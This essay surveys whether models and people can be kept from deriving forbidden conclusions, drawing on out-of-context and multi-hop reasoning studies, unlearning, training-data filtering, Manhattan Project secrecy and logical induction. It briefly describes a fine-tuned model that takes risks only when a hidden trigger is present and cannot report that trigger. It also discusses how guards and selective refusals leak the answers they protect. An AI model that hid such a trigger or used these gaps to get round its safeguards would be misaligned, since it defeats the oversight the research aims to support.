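Models are less dependable when they have to match an observation to a fact they learned separately. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed a model some replies in one of these styles, as if it had written them, and asked for its name. Answering requires abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for an observation. GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin after seeing German replies,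 but it mostly failed with the other two, and replies in Axolotl's style made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". Models described the behavior correctly more often than they gave the name, so noticing the pattern was not the only difficulty.

### How fine-tuning can supply a conclusion

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what such training changes inside a model. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the city and function tasks, and on a task in which it learned to always choose the risky option or always the safe one. They trained only a small add-on to a single layer. Whatever text the model processed, the add-on shifted its internal activity in nearly the same direction. Training a single vector instead (a list of numbers to add to that activity) worked at least as well. For the model trained to choose safe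 options, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

They hypothesize that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as Tokyo, and that training finds a vector that activates this representation. If so, training reaches the conclusion through many small adjustments, and the finished model already has it, without going through a derivation that a guard could interrupt. This mechanism could attach a new name to a city the model knows, but it is less clear how it could produce a conclusion for which the model has no existing concept.

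The explanation is incomplete. Different training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function. When the researchers trained add-ons to every layer instead of one, the model made almost none of the expected inferences about cities and functions, possibly because it fitted the training examples too closely. Whether a model infers a conclusion from the same data can therefore depend on how it is trained. In another task, models learned to take risks only when a trigger was present, but could not reliably report that they had a trigger.

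### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Training does less to make a model work out the safe's code when the two clues appear in separate documents, because knowing the code is 63 would hardly help it predict either clue. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested a similar case by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and asking questions that required combining two of them. The models could not combine two invented facts when they had to answer immediately, although they sometimes succeeded if one of the facts was real and already familiar. They were usually right when they could write out their reasoning first.

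A model that answers immediately may fail even if it completes the first step. Suppose a question asks for the teacher of Jennifer's instructor, and the instructor is Robert. According to research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the model may internally retrieve "Robert" but not use it in its later layers. It is then like a person who knows both premises but never combines them.

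Models can learn to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but they need many examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on facts about 500 fictional people connected by 20 relations, along with questions that combined those facts. They then tested the models on new combinations.

| Steps in the question | Possible sequences of relations | Training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
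|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 160,000 | 1,000,000 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

The models seem to need so much data mainly because there are so many possible sequences. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two steps, they learned four-step questions from 20,000 examples. Teaching easier questions first also reduced the data they needed. The models worked out the intermediate people in order, in successively deeper layers, so longer chains also required more layers.

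In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on many two-step questions, then tested them on questions whose linking person or thing had not appeared in any two-step training example. A standard model answered almost none of them. A new design, which explicitly passes the link to a second round of processing, answered nearly all of them in two of its three versions when training scored only the answers. When training scored every word, as is normal for language models, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both of the facts it needed.

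The largest models do better. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing any reasoning. One question asked which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse.

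A model may answer some questions like these correctly without inference. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" only because it has often seen the country and the actress mentioned together. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

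Models also combine facts more accurately when the facts are in the prompt than when they must be recalled from memory. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports tests of large models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning turned off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names, the models combined up to three of them with at least 94% accuracy. When the models had to recall the facts, accuracy was 37–64% for two steps and no more than 12% for four or more, although they had learned every fact. Smaller models may do poorly even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. The best models, with eight billion parameters, were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing.

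A model can know two facts and still fail to state what they imply when it has to answer immediately. This is an unreliable way to keep a model from reaching a conclusion, because the failure comes from a limit on ability and often disappears when the model can write down the intermediate step.

### Removing a fact and leaving its premises

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular facts. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out that a lost fact may still follow from facts the model retains. If a model no longer states that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but still states that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone can work out the lost fact. They count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it cannot be deduced from the facts the model retains. This is the problem of contraction again,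 with the added difficulty that no one can simply delete a sentence from a model.

Researchers taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictional people, and wrote 48 rules for inferring relationships. They then used four unlearning methods to remove one target relationship at a time. For each attempt, they measured how much the method had removed of a minimal set of facts whose removal would make the target underivable, and how many of the other facts remained. No method averaged 80% on both. Removing the target alone was easy, but making it underivable could require removing more than ten facts. Facts closest to the target were lost most often. On the two larger models, the best method kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

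Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to reduce this damage. They used facts from the Harry Potter books, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. For each of 100 target facts, they searched for routes by which the model could reach the target, then found the minimum set of facts that would break every route (a "minimum cut"). The table gives results for one unlearning method. The first score measures how much unlearning weakened the routes to the target, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answers stayed the same, and the third is accuracy on a general reasoning test.

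| Model | Facts removed | Routes weakened | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
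| Gemma4-31B | Target and minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The minimum cut broke most of the routes on Qwen with little damage to nearby facts. On Gemma, it left many routes partly intact, while removing all the supporting facts ruined the model's knowledge of nearby facts. Doing so with two other methods reduced Gemma's scores for both nearby facts and reasoning to zero. These were hard cases, because the researchers chose the targets with the most supporting routes. When the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, the average score for weakening routes on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73, perhaps because the search missed more routes.

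Both studies measure what someone could deduce from the facts a model still has, which may be more than the model would infer by itself. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) proposes a benchmark based on six types of inference, including modus ponens and modus tollens. Measuring what can be deduced is the safer standard for a model that reasons step by step before answering.

### Leaving out a whole subject

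Filtering the original training data avoids the need to remove knowledge from the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to about 8% of the main training data. They tested the models with questions on biology that is related to such threats but harmless in itself. Choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. By this measure, the filtered models performed at chance. The researchers found only minor effects on general knowledge and no apparent overall loss outside biology.

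The filtered models scored at chance, which suggests that they had not pieced the missing facts together from the remaining text. They could still use such facts, though, and answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They resemble someone who has heard only one of the two clues to the safe's code and could work it out once she heard the other.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to preserve. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". The models scored slightly worse than usual on biology and no worse in other subjects.

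Filtering medical text out of the training data worked better as models grew. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered one on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, and the gap was narrower for smaller models. This seems to contradict the idea that a more able reasoner will reconstruct whatever its data omit, but the models were all small, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn medicine from the few passages that the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. The filter also looks only for text about medicine, and other text may help a model learn medicine even if it contains no medical knowledge.

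### Ignorance and refusal

A filtered model can also learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows very little about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The filtered model, which had never seen the medical words, refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. It recognized medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model but was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that it had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

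When the two models refused, the filtered model had little medical knowledge to withhold, while the unfiltered model had the knowledge and declined to state it. The unfiltered model limited only what it said, like a model told not to use a word. Neither had to stop itself from drawing a conclusion that it had the premises and skill to reach.

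## Dividing knowledge among people in secret weapons programs

The developers of a filtered model control nearly everything it reads. Employers have less control over what people know, because people also learn from school, newspapers and friends, but they can decide what each person learns at work. They can compartmentalize information, dividing it so that nobody has enough to infer the whole. In the safe example, one employee would get the sum clue and another the doubling clue, and neither could work out how to open the safe, however well they reasoned. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, tried this on more than 100,000 people, including some of the best physicists alive.

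### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project from 1942. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, his staff allowed each person only the classified information that his job required. Employees worked in small teams where possible and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Managers also split up the blueprints of the plants, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that nobody could easily guess the purpose from one drawing or order.

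Groves was the only person who knew about the entire project, according to the Nuclear Museum. In an interview published by the museum, he says he did not tell the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that supplied power in the region, what the new plant in Tennessee was for.

Under Groves's rule somebody still held every premise, whereas filtering removes premises from a model's data. The secret was safe only as long as the holders didn't pool what they knew, so someone who knew enough had to decide what they could share. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory that worked on producing plutonium, and Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bomb. They agreed to exchange only information that would help the work at both places, and named the people who could exchange it. For the most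 sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to visit Chicago in person.

The rule was looser within Los Alamos, because Oppenheimer insisted on weekly talks where scientists could discuss each other's problems. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated uranium, most workers did not know what they were making. Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalls that the senior people there knew they were separating uranium, but not how powerful the bomb was or how it worked.

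A group can complete a derivation that most of its members couldn't explain, because people can carry out a calculation without knowing its purpose. In March 1944, the physicist Richard Feynman helped test a long calculation at Los Alamos before the machines for it had arrived. Each woman in a room had a desk calculator and a single operation to perform, such as cubing a number, and passed the result to the next on a card. Feynman found this much faster than having each person do every step. *Trinity by the Numbers*, by the historian Nicholas Lewis (2021), describes how Los Alamos later sent some of its calculations to Columbia University in New York. The results came back by mail without labels, so that they would mean nothing to anyone who opened them, while Feynman carried the labeled copy.

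### What the rule cost

The physicist Leo Szilard was the most outspoken critic of compartmentalization, although he had been an early advocate of secrecy. The historian Spencer Weart places him at the center of the first arguments, in 1939, over whether to keep nuclear research secret. Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany, not from his colleagues. In a draft letter of January 1942, he noted that neither he nor Enrico Fermi, who was leading the chain-reaction experiments, had clearance for all of the uranium work.

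After the war Szilard told a committee of Congress that the project could have had one of its two bomb materials eighteen months earlier. Nobody had realized that it could be produced in sufficient quantity, he said, "because the two two's were in a different compartment". Different people held the facts that together implied this, and nobody had combined them. Philosophers describe the same failure within a single mind that is divided into fragments. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy of dividing knowledge was like working with "three hands tied behind your back".

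Szilard's figure is hard to check because it depends on what his colleagues would have noticed if they had talked more, and he was not neutral. Groves considered him troublesome at best and an enemy agent at worst, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. But people on better terms with Groves made similar, milder complaints. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more people be exempt from the restrictions, and Oppenheimer worried about poor communication between Los Alamos and the other sites.

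The benefits are equally hard to measure. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that the project's investigators found no evidence of German or Japanese espionage, which may mean only that there was little of it. The Soviet Union got its most useful secrets from Los Alamos, where people could talk most freely. That is some evidence for Groves's rule, but Soviet agents also got information from the more restricted laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago.

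Oak Ridge provides a clearer example of the drawback. Los Alamos kept sending instructions for measuring the purified uranium, but the Oak Ridge staff kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why, over the army's objections. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. He asked whether the purified material would explode, which had not occurred to them.

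The army had considered this danger. It knew roughly how much material a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts, and the officers who decided what to tell the workers at Oak Ridge did not know this. Workers might have died because a permitted question, how to store the material safely, depended on the same physics as the forbidden one.

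When Oppenheimer sent Feynman to fix the problem, a colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that the staff couldn't follow rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility unless they were told the reasons. The colonel agreed. Once the engineers knew the physics, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. A list of rules would have covered only the dangers Feynman had noticed.

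### The computing group that learned its purpose

In Feynman's best-known story about secrecy, a group at Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to simulate the bomb. Many of the operators were young soldiers whom the army had chosen for their technical ability. The army told them nothing about the project, so they punched numbers without knowing what they meant, and Feynman says they finished three problems in nine months. He took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission for him to give a lecture on what they were doing. The operators were thrilled and began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision. They finished nine problems in the next three months.

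Historians' figures support a smaller improvement. Lewis reports that the group had finished eight problems by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. In *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, Archer (2021) finds that the group finished 12 problems from April to July 1945. Archer thinks Feynman probably gave his lecture that April.

| Source of the figures | Before the lecture | After the lecture | Increase in monthly rate |
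|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
| Lewis (before) and Archer (after) | 8 problems in about 9 months | 12 problems in 4 months | 3.4 times |

The second row leaves out the first three months of 1945, when the group finished at most five problems, none of them in March. Including those months would make the increase about three to four and a half times.

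Even this smaller increase had several possible causes. Faster multiplying machines came into use in November 1944. In January 1945 the laboratory moved the group's previous supervisor, who had become more interested in playing with the machines than in finishing the work. The first problem took three months partly because of machine errors, and by the summer of 1945 everyone was hurrying to prepare for the first bomb test.

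Archer attributes much of the gain to running up to three problems at once, with a different color of card for each, so that no machine stood idle. Archer and Lewis agree with Feynman that the operators improved their methods after learning the purpose. But the operators could have noticed an idle machine without knowing that the calculations were for a bomb. The lecture may have helped mainly by making them care about the result, in which case their ignorance had reduced their effort more than it had prevented any particular inference. Lewis says nobody told the women who did calculations by hand what the purpose was, so comparing them with the operators might have helped to settle this, but the women worked on too many kinds of problem for a simple count.

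### People who guessed from outside

Groves could withhold a premise only from people who didn't already have it. Physicists had been reading about nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, since early 1939. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces a February 1942 letter in which Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, recognized the difficulty. Bush wrote that if a bomb began to look practical, it would be wise to bring almost every American physicist with background knowledge into the project and put them under control. This would have limited what they said but could not have stopped them from drawing conclusions.

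Some physicists didn't know which conclusions to keep quiet about. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton, who had been reviewing the published work on fission, sent Szilard a paper with a new idea. Szilard saw that it might be very important and asked him to keep it secret. Turner was willing, but struggled to work out the principle behind the secrecy, since newspapers had just widely publicized a related discovery. Szilard could hardly have explained the principle fully without explaining why the idea mattered.

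By then a committee of American scientists was persuading most of their colleagues to withhold papers on fission, and the lack of papers became a clue to the bomb program. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had helped to discover a new form of fission in 1940. In early 1942 he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and almost nothing else on fission. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet program.

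Flerov was right, but the papers on fission might have been missing only because many physicists had stopped their ordinary research to work on radar and other weapons. Someone who didn't know the field wouldn't have noticed that papers were missing. Stalin's government also didn't depend on Flerov's reasoning, because its spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb.

In 1943, after being invited to join a secret project in New Mexico, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam borrowed a guidebook to the state from his university library in Wisconsin. The slip listing earlier borrowers had the names of physicists who had recently left for war work without saying where. Ulam now knew where they had gone, but not what they were doing. Feynman's colleagues at Princeton tried to avoid leaving a similar clue by buying their train tickets to Albuquerque at other stations. Feynman assumed that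 one ticket wouldn't matter if everyone else did this, and bought his at Princeton. The clerk, who had been handling crates addressed to Albuquerque for weeks, immediately concluded that the crates were for Feynman.

In early 1945 seven Indian scientists on an official visit to the United States asked to tour the plant in Tennessee. Security officers wanted to know who had told them about it. The visitors were annoyed and said they had deduced that the Americans were making atomic bombs, as any technical person could. This may have been true, but they would have said the same thing to protect an informant.

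Other guesses were partly right. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan wrote to the secretary of war in February 1945 to complain that he couldn't find out what the money was for. He had heard that the project involved "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. Engel found both reports far-fetched and had no good way to tell that only the first was true.

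Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1944, worried the project's security officers more. It described a uranium bomb on another planet. Army investigators suspected a leak and questioned Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell, who had supplied much of the science. Cartmill and Campbell had got their information from articles published before the secrecy began. They had concluded that such a bomb was possible, a much weaker conclusion than that the United States was building one.

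The inquiry risked revealing a more important fact, that the government was interested in atomic energy. The government had already taken this risk when it asked the press to avoid terms such as "atomic energy". In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, one of the project's leaders recalls agreeing to this request very reluctantly, because it showed editors that the government was interested. Officials added decoy words, such as "yttrium", to disguise the list's purpose. In a much-repeated story, Campbell argued to the investigators that readers would notice if atomic bombs suddenly disappeared from his magazine.

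Kodak's discovery came after the bomb was public knowledge. In late 1945 customers complained about spots on new X-ray film, and a Kodak physicist, Julian Webb, traced them to radioactive cardboard packaging from a mill in Indiana. Kodak knew about radium contamination, but this radioactivity faded much too quickly to be radium. Webb concluded that it came from the first bomb test, in New Mexico that July. Fallout had drifted more than a thousand miles and got into the river water the mill used.

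President Truman had announced the bomb in August, so Webb did not have to infer that the United States had one. His earlier work may also have helped him. A Kodak subsidiary had run one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and Oppenheimer had told Feynman that a Julian Webb was one of the technically able people there. If this was the same man, he knew far more about fission than most people who might have examined a spoiled film. Even so, security officers could not have compartmentalized the evidence, because the wind had spread the fallout.

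### Working out a design from public information

All these people inferred that something existed or had happened, which is easier than working out how to make it. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing the harder task in the Nth Country Experiment. The aim was to find out how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon with a few capable scientists and no secret information. The laboratory chose young physicists, three in all, who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They could use anything in the open literature. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it to the laboratory's experts, who told them the likely result.

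By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had produced a design that the laboratory judged credible. They never built it, and the experts' answers gave them information that a real country would have had to obtain for itself. Unlike anyone working in 1942, the young physicists also knew that such weapons worked, and they had the account of the Manhattan Project that the government published in August 1945. The result is still unusually good evidence because the laboratory set the question before anyone knew the answer, whereas most other cases are known only because somebody guessed correctly.

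Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, attempted something similar in the late 1970s. He wanted to show that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb did more to prevent public debate than to stop other countries from building one. He read encyclopedias and government publications, visited weapons plants and interviewed knowledgeable people, but had no access to classified documents. From these sources he put together an account of the bomb's basic principle and wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin.

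In March 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop publication. Under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whatever its source. Officials could therefore argue that Morland had reached a forbidden conclusion even if all his premises were public. No government has come closer to forbidding a derivation, but officials could act only once he had written the conclusion down.

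By going to court, the government also revealed that the article was at least partly right. A safeguard that refuses to answer only when the answer matters has the same weakness. Other people set out to find the secret, and in September a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Morland soon printed a correction, and he might have found his mistakes more slowly if nobody had paid attention.

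### The workers who did not guess or did not ask

These stories make compartmentalization look weaker than it was, because people who guessed correctly are more likely to tell their stories than people who guessed wrong or never wondered. If only one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's workers had worked out its purpose, there would still be more than a hundred stories to tell. Memory probably adds to the effect, since someone who considered several possibilities before Hiroshima might afterwards remember only the right one.

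Many ordinary workers seem to have known there was a secret but not what it was. Margaret Johnson, a mathematics graduate from a town near Los Alamos, recalled that everyone in the area knew about the project but not its purpose. She asked whether it needed someone with her training and got a job doing calculations. Geoffrey Chew, who later became a leading theoretical physicist, did calculations for the mathematician John von Neumann during the war. According to the Nuclear Museum, he did not understand what the equations were for, so his ability was not enough to work out their purpose without the context.

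A person could work at Los Alamos without finding out that the project was building an atomic bomb. David Greenglass, an army machinist there who later passed secrets to the Soviet Union, testified in 1951 that he had learned what he was working on from his wife, who had heard it from his brother-in-law, the Soviet agent Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass had strong reason to play down what he had known when he testified, but his account illustrates how someone can be close to the evidence without putting it together.

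People who could have worked out the secret and chose not to are harder to find. One woman who did calculations at Los Alamos told the Nuclear Museum she knew that the work was connected with the war and would probably end it quickly if it succeeded, that it involved a great deal of mathematics, and that many of her problems came from Robert Serber, a well-known theoretical physicist. "But that's as far as I went," she said, "and I didn't ask any questions." She may have decided not to pursue the question, but she may also have been obeying the rules, which forbade workers to discuss their jobs with anyone except certain supervisors, or she may not have been curious. Her remark also doesn't show that she could have found the answer if she had tried.

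Feynman more obviously chose not to know something, though he did it for fun. He asked his wife and father to send him coded letters without the key, so that he could try to break the codes. The censors at Los Alamos insisted that the key come with the letter. Feynman objected that he didn't want to see it, so they agreed to take it out before he got the letter. This worked because someone else could hold the key, and because Feynman wanted to work out the answer himself rather than be told it.

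Harry Truman was more like someone who promises not to work out a code. In 1943, as a senator, he led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and it began to ask about the project's large land purchases. When Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him in June that the purchases were part of an important secret development, Truman said he needed to hear no more and would stop asking. A month later he wrote to a friend that he had learned the land was for a plant to make a terrific explosion for a secret weapon. By March 1944, with complaints of waste still reaching his committee, he was asking again.

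## Believing a conclusion without deriving it

A month after Truman agreed to ask no more about the secret plants, he believed he knew what one of them was for, though he couldn't have explained how the weapon would work. Mathematicians, too, often believe statements they can't prove. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Bernhard Riemann's 1859 remark that "it is very probable that all roots are real". Riemann put the proof aside after a few failed attempts because he didn't need it for his immediate purpose. Many mathematicians believed his statement, now known as the Riemann hypothesis, long before anyone proved it. So a reasoner may be confident of a conclusion it hasn't derived, and in that case skipping the derivation does little to keep it ignorant.

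### Uncertainty about what follows

Someone who knows exactly what program a computer runs can still be unsure what it will print. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives two possible reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she didn't see, or she may not have had time to work out the result, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. She would have to look at the coin to settle the first doubt, but she could settle the second just by thinking. Her doubt about π is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things she already knows. In the safe example, a person with only the sum clue is uncertain about the world. If she also has the doubling clue but hasn't combined the two, her uncertainty about the code is logical.

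Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so it can't represent doubt about the result of a calculation. Yet some credences are clearly better than others for someone who hasn't done the calculation. If she has no quick way of predicting the digits of π, she should be about 10% confident that a particular distant digit is a 7, and a credence of 90% would be hard to defend.

### Beliefs as prices

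Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for such credences based on a stock market. Each sentence in a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 50 cents therefore represents a credence of 0.5.

Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner doesn't have to produce these proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining the process as a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database.

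The traders are computer programs that see the history of prices and place orders. Each must work out its orders in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A trader's shares have a possible value for each way of labeling sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the reasoner if the highest of these values grows without limit while the lowest never falls below some fixed amount. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

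Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard for any deductive process. Roughly, their program combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" as the days pass, and sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade.

Logical inductors can learn to believe theorems before anyone proves them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call this provability induction. Suppose an efficient program can generate a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and write Pₙ(φₙ) for the price of the nth theorem on day n. Then

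Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞,

even if the proof of each theorem appears long after the day on which the reasoner prices it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas often without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After checking enough of the formulas, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

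### What the market does to a blind spot

Suppose a reasoner decides to leave a whole family of theorems underived, and keeps the price of each at 50 cents. A trader that can list the family buys one share, waits for the proof to appear, and then buys the next. Each proof turns a 50-cent share into a dollar. The trader never holds more than one share whose value is in doubt, so after k proofs its profit is at least

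0.5k − 0.5 dollars.

After a thousand proofs the trader is at least $499.50 ahead, and it was never more than 50 cents behind. Its profit has no limit, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor. A price of 99 cents would also fail, because the trader would still gain a cent on each theorem.

The same is true if there is only one forbidden conclusion. Once its proof has appeared, a trader can buy another share every day and is certain to make 50 cents on each. Keeping the conclusion off the list of theorems doesn't help, because if the list contains p and "if p then q", every permitted way of labeling the sentences makes q true, so a share in q is still worth a dollar.

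If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, 50 cents is the right price for "the nth digit is even" until someone calculates the digit. About half of these sentences are provable, but no trader can pick them out in time. A reasoner can therefore remain uncertain for a while about facts that follow no usable pattern, but not about theorems that an efficient program could list.

The argument requires the reasoner to price every sentence in its language. Removing the forbidden sentences from that language would prevent anyone from trading in them. But if the reasoner still prices "the first digit is 6" and "the second digit is 3" at a dollar each, it effectively knows the code. Removing a sentence, like forgetting a concept, is useful only if the beliefs the reasoner can still express don't determine the answer.

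One could instead restrict the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter definition of efficiency would produce "dumber" inductors that run faster. That restriction would make the reasoner worse at many subjects, not just the forbidden one. A narrower rule could stop traders from buying the forbidden sentences and everything equivalent to them, but someone would first have to identify those equivalents.

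These guarantees also apply only in the long run. A reasoner could keep a wrong price for a million days, then correct it, and still be a logical inductor, because a trader could make only a limited profit from the mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how quickly prices improve are poor, and that their algorithm can't represent a choice to leave a question alone because it doesn't decide what to think about. The result is therefore a strong objection to a permanent blind spot, but it implies very little about what a particular reasoner will believe next year.

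A guard that predicts where a line of thought is heading can reveal the forbidden conclusion to the reasoner. No algorithm can always determine whether some premises imply such a conclusion, but a guard could learn to guess well. If the guard becomes 95% confident that premises the reasoner accepts imply a particular conclusion, and the reasoner has access to that estimate, the reasoner should be about as confident of the conclusion. A guard avoids this problem if it predicts only that a calculation will reveal some code, without predicting which one.

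### How good are mathematicians' expectations?

Logical inductors are too slow to use in practice, but mathematicians' expectations offer a rough test of how reliable belief without proof can be. A famous example is the unsolved question of whether P = NP, meaning whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The computer scientist William Gasarch polled researchers on this question, and the share who thought P and NP were different rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019.

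Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces reasons Gasarch wrote down about two years earlier for believing that SAT has no fast method. SAT is the problem of whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. Many people had looked for a fast method without success, but Gasarch was more impressed that one would give fast methods for every problem in NP. He also believed that no subquadratic method exists for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. He could cite failed attempts for 3SUM too, but no similarly broad consequence that made success implausible.

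In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several questions on which mathematicians already had expectations.

| Question | Common expectation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Yes |
| Are VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, different? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis true? | Yes | No |
| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | 2 | 9/4 |

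The Riemann hypothesis implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. This resemblance to chance was one reason to believe the hypothesis. Shortly before the full proof, AI had also proved a weaker version, which Aaronson says already had most of the consequences for number theory. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof that VP and VNP differ as confirming another conjecture, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem.

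The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method of solving 3-SAT, a version of SAT with short clauses, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables, where c is a fixed positive number. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer, because the exponent in its running time grows slightly more slowly than n. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive limits on how fast computers could solve many other problems, and those results lost their support. Someone who uses an unproved belief as a premise likewise risks losing the support for every conclusion she draws from it.

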